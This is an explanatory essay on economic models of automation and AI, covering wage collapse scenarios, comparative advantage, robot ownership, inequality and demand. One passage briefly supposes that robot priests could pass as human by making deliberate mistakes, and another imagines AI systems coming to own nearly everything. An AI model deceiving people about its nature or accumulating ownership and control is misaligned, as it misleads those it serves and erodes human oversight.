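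In the fourth future, many tasks are automated suddenly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse much as in the five-year case. But investment continues, and by around year nine there are enough machines to make people scarce again, so wages start growing. This is perhaps the closest of the four to a world in which software quickly takes over office work and Brooks turns out to be right that robots will struggle to match human hands. The model does not include debts such as mortgages, which workers would still owe during the years of low wages.

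All four simulations let owners move machines freely from one task to another. Since a real machine such as a lorry can't do every task, Korinek and Suh also examine machines built for one kind of task. If a breakthrough makes a whole group of tasks automatable before anyone has built the machines to do them, nothing changes at first, because people still do the work. As the new machines arrive, wages fall steadily until the machines have taken over the whole group. After that, more of the same machines raise wages, since they make those tasks cheaper and the people displaced are already doing something else. On this account, a breakthrough in robot hands would lower wages only as fast as factories could build the robots.

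### Hanson's model

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, had already described much of this. In his model, too, every job makes the others more valuable, and people have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. Computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Cheap computers make the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages rise for a long time, but they can then fall dramatically.

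Hanson differs from Korinek and Suh about what happens after the fall. In their main model, the wage stops at A. In his, computers keep getting cheaper, so the wage keeps falling. Someone who buys a machine now must earn the interest on its price and also make up for the fact that the same machine will cost less next year. The wage that competes with the machine is therefore:

wage = (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline) × price of the machine

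If a robot that does one worker's job costs $20,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent and the robot's price halves every two years, the formula gives a wage of about $7,900 a year, and half that two years later. Hanson noted that wages might fall below what a human needs to survive.

Growth speeds up because the workforce can expand as fast as factories can make computers. With parameter values that Hanson called conservative, the world economy's growth rate rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, and the economy doubles every 18 months. In one of his examples, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years.

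Hanson also finds that once intelligent machines outnumber people, average consumption across machines and people must fall, as in Malthus's theory that population growth cancels any gain in living standards. Human consumption can still rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of the capital.

Hanson's growth rate depends heavily on the two-year halving, which described computer chips and would be optimistic for robot bodies. With the five-year halving that Bank of America expects for a humanoid's parts, his formula gives growth of about 21 per cent a year instead of 45. He also assumed that factories could produce any number of machines instantly and that the machines never wore out. He cited his own projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. He stressed that the projection was very uncertain, and it hasn't come true.

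### A smaller share of a larger income

In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and B. N. Kausik, an independent researcher, argue that a falling labour share has more often been good than bad for workers in rich countries, though it is often read as bad news. The average wage is the labour share times output per hour of work. Automation lowers the labour share and raises output per hour, as it did in the warehouse.

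In a model of a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Automation raises the average wage when the labour share is above that level and lowers the wage when the share is below it.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. For the United States, they find that a 1 per cent fall in the share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, raises the average wage by about 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other countries the share rose slightly after 1995, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

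The theorem fits the Korinek-Suh model well. With ten machines per worker, the wage rises as the labour share falls to about 65 per cent, then declines as the share falls further. As the theorem requires, the labour share at which the wage peaks depends on the amount of capital. It is 85 per cent with one machine per worker and 55 per cent with a hundred.

But the two papers disagree about whether rich countries have automated past the point where wages peak. Korinek and Suh's simulated economy starts with 4.6 worker-equivalents of machinery per worker. With that much machinery, the wage would be highest at a labour share of about 71 per cent. The economy's actual share is 66 per cent, so it is already slightly past the peak, and more automation would lower the wage unless people also built more machines. Autor and Kausik conclude that every country they study has not yet reached it.

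The reason seems to be how each pair measures capital. Korinek and Suh count it by how many workers it could replace, and choose the starting amount to match the observed labour share. Autor and Kausik count it in dollars (or euros) per hour worked. Their formula in effect treats a dollar of equipment as equal to one hour of work a year, so about $2,000 of equipment could replace a full-time worker. The parts of a humanoid cost many times that. If machines were that cheap, giving them more tasks would almost always raise wages. The estimate also uses the logarithm of capital per hour, which changes with the unit. Counted in thousands of dollars, American capital per hour would be below one, its logarithm negative, and the estimated effect would probably change sign. So the theorem is sound, but the evidence that all twelve countries have room for more automation is weak.

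Even if the estimates are right, they cover small changes in the labour share. The American share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year over the period, and a share of 9 per cent is far outside the range of the data. Autor and Kausik also note that their result concerns average wages and does not hold when the labour share falls because firms have gained market power.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model, which simulates the American economy up to 2030 and suggests how the early part of the path might look. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent. The average wage is 9.7 per cent higher, but unemployment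 reaches 11.9 per cent, so total labour income is almost unchanged. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) stressed this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, since 45 per cent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 per cent of the economy without AI.

This result is sensitive to how much more capital people supply when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that for every 1 per cent rise in what capital earns, people supply 3 per cent more of it. If people supply only 1 per cent more, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI. If they supply as much as firms want at an unchanged return, it is 30 per cent higher. The last case illustrates a theorem by the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning that new technology can't lower the average wage if the return on capital stays fixed. That condition fails once machines can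 do every task. In the Korinek-Suh model, one more machine then always earns A, however many there are, so the return on capital never comes back down.

Averages also hide large differences between workers. In the same extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs, from management to office work, is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34 per cent higher. Displaced office workers move towards building, repair and care, where labour has become relatively scarce. But Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of the model, which is why they stop at 2030. The higher wages for electricians and carers depend on robots not doing those jobs, and humanoid robot companies say they are building machines to do them.

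## What could hold human wages up or push them down

Some economists expect people to still have paid work even if robot companies build machines that can do everything an electrician or a carer does, because the machines will have more valuable things to do. The argument goes back to David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

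### Comparative advantage

Suppose a robot can either earn its owner $100 an hour building turbines or give four haircuts an hour. A barber gives two an hour and can't build turbines, so the robot is better at both jobs. But each hour the robot spends cutting hair costs its owner $100 in lost turbine earnings, or $25 per haircut. The barber can charge slightly less than that and earn almost $50 an hour.

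The most she can earn depends on what robots earn elsewhere. If factories build so many robots that one more hour of turbine work brings in only $10, a robot haircut costs $2.50 and she can earn at most $5 an hour. Cutting hair is still her comparative advantage, which guarantees her something useful to do, but her pay depends on machine time staying expensive.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how expensive it would remain to have machines do people's work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, machines run on compute, meaning computing power and, for physical work, the energy that goes with it. AGI exists once a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work people do. The stock of compute then grows without limit.

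Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning output can grow forever without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

In the long run, AI can do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. When all work is of this kind, output is

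Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is what one more unit of compute produces. A worker's pay is

wage = A × compute needed to replace that worker

People specialise in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to automate, because it pays them the most. Supplementary work can stay entirely human, but only if it pays less than it would cost to automate. This happens only when so many people are available to do the work that replacing them isn't worth the compute.

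The limit on wages doesn't rise as the economy grows, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing all 8.3 billion people would take 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second. The world's computers would reach that after their total computing power doubled 16 to 23 more times. From then on, the labour share would be below a half, and each further doubling would roughly halve it.

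Restrepo rejects the idea, which Ricardo's argument might seem to support, that AI should do some bottleneck tasks and leave the rest to people. If AI produced all the energy and people moved all the goods, energy would grow with compute, but deliveries would be limited to what the workforce could manage. Eventually it would be worth moving some compute into deliveries. He adds that only one of the two countries in Ricardo's example has to specialise. When one country is much larger, as AI is in this comparison, it makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the small country trades.

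### Whether average wages would end up higher

Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a thousand workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. They would produce output worth their old wages, while the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. Competitive markets already maximize output from the available people and compute, so the move can't raise the total. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones. This applies to total wages, and workers in some trades could still lose heavily.

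In Restrepo's result, "before AGI" formally means an economy with no compute and no automation at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, that workers may not gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In the Korinek-Suh economy with ten machines for each worker, the wage under full automation is the same as with no automation, as Restrepo's result allows, but far below its peak under partial automation. A zone that kept today's tractors and power stations would have to pay for them, in competition with the AGI economy outside.

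Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. They cite an analysis of computer vision in which human labour stays cheaper than automation for decades in some tasks, even if the cost of automation halves every year. But they also report that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved the training of language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. If compute did become scarce, workers would benefit for a while, because comparative advantage protects wages only when machine time is expensive.

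They also worry that the owners of AI companies might gain so much political power that workers would no longer be paid the value of what they produce. Restrepo assumes that workers are paid this value.

Even if average wages rise, the transition could be rough. Restrepo finds that pay in each trade changes gradually if compute is the limit. If new algorithms are the limit, pay changes in jumps, and it always drops when AI learns to do the last task that only workers in that trade could do. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large but temporary premiums. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this to American construction, where workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than other builders. That premium comes largely from the rush to build data centres, so it may not outlast the boom.

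### Horses

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that human workers would lose their importance much as farm horses had when tractors arrived. Machines had at first increased the demand for horses. In the nineteenth century, railways carried freight between towns and horses hauled it to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900 and reached about 26 million in the 1910s. It then fell to about 3 million by 1960 as lorries and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing. Wages in the Korinek-Suh model rise and then collapse in much the same way.

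Horses always had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but for most of them the value of that work fell below the cost of their keep, and farmers stopped breeding them.

People can do many more things than horses, which protects them until machines can do those things too. People can also own property that brings in income without work, though many own very little.

Firms' need for customers doesn't necessarily prevent wages from collapsing, although a common objection to the comparison is that horses, unlike workers, don't buy anything. In *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2016), Berg, Buffie and Zanna, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and one at Indiana University, model an economy in which the owners of capital buy the additional output, partly as consumer goods and partly as new robots and buildings. Production keeps growing, everything sells, and wages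 fall. They acknowledge that they left out the problem of keeping up demand when spending power is so concentrated, so a slump is possible, but it wouldn't bring wages back up.

People can also vote, which is probably the most important difference, because voters can tax robots' owners or change who owns the robots. The political power of AI companies therefore matters a lot to the comparison.

### Work that people want done by people

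People may keep some jobs even if machines can do them better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Thompson and colleagues add athletes, because spectators pay to see people struggle and win.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is strong. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and is as skilled as the best in the world, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human. Few parents would refuse their sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. Korinek and Suh suggest two ways that "nostalgic" jobs, which people prefer humans to do, could disappear. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people who make more mistakes. Robot priests might become impossible to tell from human ones, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes.

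Total wages equal what everyone spends, directly or indirectly, on human work, which is now about 60 per cent of income in a rich country. If output per person grew tenfold, average pay would stay the same even with that share at 6 per cent, and would more than triple with it at 20 per cent. If output only doubled, the share would have to be at least 30 per cent to keep average pay from falling.

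Similarly, in the Korinek-Suh model, workers are scarce as long as the share of tasks reserved for them is larger than 1 ÷ (1 + machines per worker). This threshold is about 9 per cent with ten machines per worker and about 1 per cent with a hundred. With a hundred machines per worker, reserving 2 per cent of tasks for people gives a wage four times what they would earn with no machines, and reserving 5 per cent gives about 19 times as much. A fairly small amount of human-only work could therefore support high wages in a very rich economy, provided people want it done by humans.

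The prices of human services have long been rising relative to other prices. The economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s with the example of a string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Other industries have become more productive and pay more, so concert halls have to pay more too or lose their musicians. But musicians' pay rises this way only if they have well-paid alternatives. If robots take those other jobs, the people who had them start looking for work in human services. In *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2018), the slides for a conference talk, Berg, Buffie and Zanna added a sector that robots can't enter to their model. They found that so many displaced low-skilled workers would crowd into it that its prices, and so their wages, were unlikely to rise.

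Governments could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible in the scenario where machines could do everything after 20 years. The government has no reason to step in until year 14. After that, it holds automation back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

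### Land, energy and minerals

In Restrepo's model and the main Korinek-Suh model, an economy can grow indefinitely by adding machines. But land and minerals are in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, M, whose owners receive a tenth of all income, the wage after workers lose their scarcity becomes

w = 0.9 × A × (M / (K + L))^0.1

Each additional machine now lowers the wage a little because it leaves less of the resource for each worker or machine. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising forever, and workers stop being scarce after 25 years.

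Investors keep building machines until a new one earns only enough to cover its wear and reward them for waiting. With the chosen parameters, that is 14 per cent of its price a year. Workers then earn the same as a machine, 0.14, whereas in the main model wages stop falling at 0.5. Meanwhile, output has grown enormously, and the owners of the resource still get a tenth of it.

Wages can also fall below the cost of living, because people need far more land than robots do. A humanoid using 300 watts day and night would need perhaps 30 to 60 square metres of solar farm. The world uses about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person, plus pasture. If robots and people competed for the same land, rents and food prices would rise, and a wage that only matched a robot's earnings might not buy enough to eat. Horses were in a similar position in the 1910s, when American farmers used about a quarter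 of their cropland to grow feed for them. Tractors freed that land for other uses.

This would take a very large number of robots. Powering one for each person alive would require solar farms equal in area to 2 or 3 per cent of the world's cropland, though the panels could go in deserts. Musk's hundred billion would need an area equal to 20 to 40 per cent of that cropland, before counting data centres and factories.

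Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. A higher total only helps workers who own some of those resources or whose government taxes the resources.

### Cheaper machines and average wages

Economists have a general argument that new technology raises wages, and it covers robots as long as they aren't perfect substitutes for people. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, compare economies that have fully adjusted to their technology, some with better technology than others. Leaving out materials, whatever output doesn't go to the owners of capital goes to workers:

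total wages = output − (r + δ) × K

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which machines wear out and K is the value of the machines. Firms add machines until the last one brings in exactly what it costs, r + δ per dollar of its value, so additional machines don't reduce what is left for workers. The gain from the better technology itself goes to wages.

Suppose an economy uses machines worth 400 to produce output worth 100 a year. Using the machines costs 10 per cent of their value a year, so their owners receive 40 and workers receive the other 60. If an invention raises output to 110 with the same machines at the same yearly cost, owners still receive 40 and workers receive 70.

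With many kinds of goods and workers, average wages still rise as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. Caselli and Manning also prove that at least one type of worker must gain, and that all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations, because pay then rises together in every occupation.

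The result depends on the return to capital staying the same. If the invention raised the yearly cost of machines to 13 per cent, owners would receive 52 and workers 58, less than workers had before. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason to expect that rise, though they note that wages could also fall if firms gained market power or if robots needed some scarce mineral. They leave open what happens before robots become identical to people.

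Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, show that the return to capital could stay high for decades. In their model, robots compete with workers, while traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, makes both more productive. The model assumes that only the owners of capital save.

When robots improve, owners invest more in them and less in traditional capital. In one example, robots gradually become three times as productive, with an elasticity of substitution between robots and workers of 2.5. The stock of traditional capital takes 14 years to recover to its original level, and the wage takes 20. In the long run, output is 71 per cent higher and the wage is 24 per cent higher, but the labour share falls from 61 to 44 per cent. Berg and colleagues calculate that protecting workers' incomes during the 20 years before the wage recovers would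 require transfers of at most 2.7 per cent of GDP a year.

Under other assumptions, wages stay low for between 12 and more than 50 years. Much depends on how easily robots can replace people, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 20, even a 20 per cent improvement in robots keeps the wage below its starting level for more than 280 years. If robots are perfect substitutes, the simulated wage falls permanently by 13 per cent while owners' incomes grow without limit. Historical data on computers and similar equipment point to an elasticity of between 2 and 3. Finance & Development (2023), the IMF's magazine, reported that this equipment seems to have become a closer substitute for unskilled workers over the previous 30 years.

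The two results are compatible if robots are imperfect substitutes. Once the economy that Berg and colleagues describe has settled down, the return to capital is back where it started and wages are higher, as Caselli and Manning would predict. The harm to wages comes in the decades before that, which a comparison of settled economies leaves out. It occurs because only owners save and new capital takes time to install. If investors supplied all the capital firms wanted at an unchanged return, wages would rise from the start.

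They also make different assumptions about changing jobs. In a version where robots replace only low-skilled workers, Berg and colleagues find that skilled pay rises by 56 to 157 per cent in the long run, while low-skilled pay falls by 26 to 56 per cent. This version assumes that nobody can move from one group to the other. If everyone could, both groups would gain. "Skilled" here means hard for robots to replace, so the term could fit a nurse better than an accountant.

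Free choice of career may not be enough, however, if people learn senior jobs by doing junior ones. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model a career in which young workers do simple tasks and experienced workers do demanding ones. Suppose that juniors earn $40,000 and seniors $60,000, and that automating junior tasks makes production only slightly cheaper. If automation cuts junior pay to $38,000, senior pay rises to about $62,100 under the paper's formulas. Total pay is almost the same, but more of it comes later. If people need a 50 per cent return to wait for the senior stage, the career is worth $79,400 to someone starting out, down from $80,000. Fewer young people choose it, so the economy ends up with fewer experienced workers and output falls. Workers who were already senior gain, because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower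 junior pay.

Larger savings reverse the result. When Asriyan and colleagues fit the model to the American economy and its industrial robots, total output, including what people produce outside paid work, rises. But so many people leave the labour force that GDP hardly grows.

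## Who owns the robots and who gets the income

Falling wages matter less to someone who owns some of the robots. Suppose ten people live in an economy with 100 robots that can do any job, and each person and each robot produces one unit a year. Output is 110 units. If everyone owns ten robots, everyone gets 11 units. If one person owns 70 robots and the other nine share the remaining 30 equally, the big owner gets 71 units and the others get about 4.3 each. Someone who owned no robots would get only the 1 unit they produce themselves.

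Each person earns a wage of 1 unit in all these cases, and wages total 9 per cent of output. Economic growth doesn't change the wage. If the number of robots rises to 1,000 and ownership stays in the same proportions, the big owner gets 701 units, the others get about 34 each, and someone with no robots still gets 1.

### How concentrated ownership is

The richest tenth of the world's people own three quarters of its wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half. Their share of the world's wealth has risen from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to over 6 per cent. They have almost €1 billion each on average, while people in the poorest half have about €6,500, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half,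 Study Finds* (2025).

Paul Donovan, chief economist of the Swiss bank UBS, thinks growth in the middle of the wealth distribution matters more than growth at the top, according to Fortune (2026). But ordinary families hold much of their wealth as housing, and better robots don't increase the income from a house. Company owners would benefit most directly.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for American share ownership. The table divides 1,000 robots among 100 people in the same proportions and assumes each person earns a wage of 1.

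| Group | Share of stocks, 2023 | Robots per person | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | 540 | 541 |
| Next 9 | 39% | 43 | 44 |
| Next 40 | 6% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Poorest 50 | 1% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A worker whose wage fell from 4.7 to 1, as in the Korinek-Suh economy with ten machines per worker, would need the income from 3.7 robots to make up the difference. In the table, 90 of the 100 people own fewer than two robots.

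Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, concluded that workers must own part of the capital that replaces them. "Without ownership stakes, workers will become serfs", he wrote, as quoted in IZA's *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015). Employees could own shares in their own firm or receive part of its profits. That would help while firms still have employees, but a worker whose job disappears may stop acquiring shares when she needs them most, and a firm with no staff would have no employees to give shares to. In *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work* (2018), Freeman says that spreading the gains to everyone would also take pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

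### When robots make the next generation poorer

Most people who buy shares pay for them out of their wages. If robots lower those wages, young people can afford fewer robots, and the whole economy may end up with less capital.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how. People work when young, save half their wages, and live on their savings when old. The savings buy machines that need workers, such as lathes, which wear out within a generation. At first the young earn 200 and save 100, which grows to 200 by retirement. The economy produces 400 per generation, split equally between workers and retirees.

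Then someone invents a robot that needs no workers and returns 2.5 times its cost. Investors buy robots instead of lathes until lathes are scarce enough to return 2.5 as well. If workers and lathes always split the output they produce together equally, this happens when only 64 is invested in lathes, and the wage drops to 160. People who saved before the invention gain, retiring on 250, and output rises to 410.

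But the young now save only 80, so the next generation has fewer robots, and output falls to 360. The better technology leaves every later generation poorer, consuming 80 when young and 200 when old, compared with 100 and 200 before the invention.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda describe this pattern in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, where output rises for a while, then wages and consumption can fall. In *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, they find that the harm is more likely when people save little, when buyers readily switch between goods that robots can make and goods they can't, and when workers depend heavily on ordinary machinery. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots hurt in the long run while large ones help. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues likewise find in *Robots Are Us* (2015) that smart machines can leave everyone worse off in the long run.

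Transfers between generations can prevent this. In the example, suppose each generation of retirees gives 40 to the young. The young then have 200 again and save 100, which becomes 250. After giving 40 to the next generation, they have 210 to retire on, more than before the invention. Output stays at 410.

The result depends on who saves. In these models, saving comes from the wages of the young, and nobody leaves money to their children. Berg and colleagues assumed instead that only owners save, and in their model wages eventually recover. In practice, workers and owners both save, but the rich save a larger share of their income. A shrinking stock of machines therefore seems less likely than a growing stock owned by fewer people.

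### Higher returns for people who are already rich

Caselli and Manning argue that new technology raises average wages, assuming that the return on capital doesn't change. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo drop that assumption in *Uneven Growth* (2022). In their model, automation makes firms want more capital, and people supply it only if it earns a higher return. Automation therefore increases inequality by raising the return on wealth as well as by widening differences in pay.

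In the earlier example of an economy with machines worth 400, if their yearly cost rose from 10 to 12.5 per cent, the owners would get the whole gain from the invention, and people who live on wages alone would be no better off.

Higher returns also make fortunes grow faster. Wealth doubles in about 14 years if it grows by 5 per cent a year, and in about ten if it grows by 7 per cent. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the wealth of billionaires and people with over a hundred million has grown by about 8 per cent a year since the 1990s, nearly twice as fast as that of the poorest half. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because globalisation, monopoly profits and lower taxes could also have caused the growth.

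### Was Piketty right too early?

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, and that only strong redistribution or shocks such as large wars interrupt this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. If robots can do every job, this correction stops, because an additional robot doesn't need a person to make it useful.

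Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. American incomes before redistribution have a Gini of 0.42, and American wealth has one of 0.75. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini of income would rise to about 0.75. But stock ownership has a Gini of more than 0.9, and ownership of private AI start-ups is even more concentrated, so they suggest that the Gini of income might reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

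Inequality could then keep rising. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year, and one saves 90 per cent of its income while the other saves half. After 50 years the first family is more than six times as rich as the second, and after a century about 42 times. The second family's children could catch up by earning high wages in an economy that needs workers, but not in a fully automated one. The rich may also earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that small savers can't. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

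Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because investors can move their money. If robots earned 100 per cent a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country could, within a year, have more than twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country.

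In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He points out that people build more machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Equipment might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, since each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete. With another 3 per cent for waiting, a new machine would have to earn 33 per cent of its price each year, however many machines there already are. If returns fall below that, investors stop adding machines, and workers might keep 20 or 30 per cent of income.

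Whether returns would fall that far depends mostly on the supply of land, energy and minerals. Even with Albrecht's figures, returns in Korinek and Suh's model stay high enough unless the supply of such a resource is fixed.

Inequality can be extreme even if the labour share stays above zero. Suppose everyone earns the same wage and all capital is owned in the same proportions as American stocks. With a capital share of 40 per cent, the richest 1 per cent get about 22 per cent of income. With a capital share of 70 per cent, which Albrecht regards as possible, they get 38 per cent and the poorest half get about 16 per cent.

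Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax is high enough, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. He adds that investors could respond this way even more easily if robots could copy themselves and move anywhere.

This is a serious problem as long as people and machines need each other. But in the Korinek-Suh model, once machines can do every task, the wage doesn't depend on how many there are, so a tax that reduced their number would slow growth without lowering wages. Trammell and Patel accept the slower growth. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Albrecht cites, notes that governments could also tax consumption or land.

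In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds the premises implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people would keep owning the capital and that courts would enforce property rights over unlimited fortunes, in a world where AI systems do all the work and make all the investment decisions. If AI systems could own property, he argues, they would soon own nearly everything. If people did stay in control, he doubts that inequality would be a great problem in itself, since even a very small tax would give everyone an enormous income. In the 100-person example, sharing out a tenth of the income from robots would double the income of someone who owned none. He worries more that great wealth turns into political power. That power could also prevent a government from collecting the small tax.

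### Who would buy what the robots make

Many people expect a highly automated economy to fail because robots don't buy things and people without wages can't. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, writes that this danger doesn't appear in any single company's accounts, only in all of them added together.

Whatever buyers pay for output is somebody's income. In the ten-person economy, people receive 110 units of income for 110 units of output, even if one person gets 71 of them. She can spend what she doesn't need for food on a yacht, on hiring some of her neighbours or on building more robots. Robots would then make fewer things for people with low incomes and more for her. Businesses have little reason to keep filling warehouses with goods that nobody can afford, as they do in stories like *R.U.R.*

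In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht makes a similar point about a scenario in which AI causes layoffs, laid-off workers spend less, and firms respond with more AI. He argues that total output can't keep rising while every kind of spending falls, and that falling prices encourage people to buy more.

A slump is still possible if owners save and nobody wants to invest the savings. Suppose an economy produces 100, workers get 60 and spend it all, and owners get 40 and spend half. Firms invest the remaining 20. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 50 per cent. Owners still spend half their income, so consumption falls to 75 per cent of output. If firms still invest only 20, total spending can support output of only 80, a fifth less than before, even though the economy could now produce more. If investment rises to 25, output stays at 100.

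Fornaro and Wolf (2026) analyse this problem with a fuller model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. If the central bank doesn't react, weak sales also discourage investment, which can cause a slump with high unemployment. If it cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, firms invest in the new technology and output booms. Over time workers' consumption rises too, because output grows by more than their share of it falls.

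The central bank might not manage this alone. Early on, keeping people employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, interest rates might have to fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf recommend supplementing monetary policy with employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, and they stress that they aren't predicting a slump.

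Other economists argue that firms could harm one another even if they all foresaw the problem. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model competing firms that sell to their own and each other's workers. For example, ten firms might each pay a worker 100 for a job that AI can do for 70. A laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of her lost income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore saves the firm 30 but reduces the industry's sales by 35.

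The firm that lays her off loses only a tenth of those sales, or 3.5, so it gains 26.5 by automating. If all ten firms automate, each saves 30 and loses 35. They would all have been better off keeping their staff, but a firm that kept its staff while the others automated would still lose sales and save nothing. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales, whereas a monopolist would bear the whole loss and so would take it into account.

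Much of this depends on the assumption that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners buy those products, the problem shrinks but needn't disappear. With the numbers above, owners who spent everything they saved by automating would return only 30 of the lost 35. If AI did the job for 30 instead of 70, each layoff would save 70, and owners would make up the loss by spending half of that. The model also treats what firms pay for AI as money that leaves the industry for good. In the economy as a whole, chip makers and power companies receive that money and spend or invest it.

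In the model's basic version, firms make as much as before and sell all of it at a lower price. The lower price benefits anyone who still has money to spend, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this gain when they add up wages and profits. Their argument gives good reason to expect that some industries will automate too fast, and that falling profits will be a sign of it, but much less reason to think that a robot economy would run out of buyers.

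### Countries that own robots and countries that don't

Average income is about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and about €10 in sub-Saharan Africa, even after the World Inequality Lab adjusts for price differences. Poor countries have been able to narrow such gaps by importing equipment and know-how, which make workers far more productive where many produce little for lack of them. Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. A region growing two percentage points faster would need roughly 130 years to close a thirteenfold gap.

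Full automation would take away this advantage. Suppose one country has 20 robots per person and another has one, and each person and each robot produces one unit. Incomes per person are then 21 and 2. If both countries double their robots, incomes rise to 41 and 3, and the richer country's income goes from about 10 times the other's to nearly 14 times. As both keep doubling their robots, the income ratio approaches 20, the initial ratio of robots per person.

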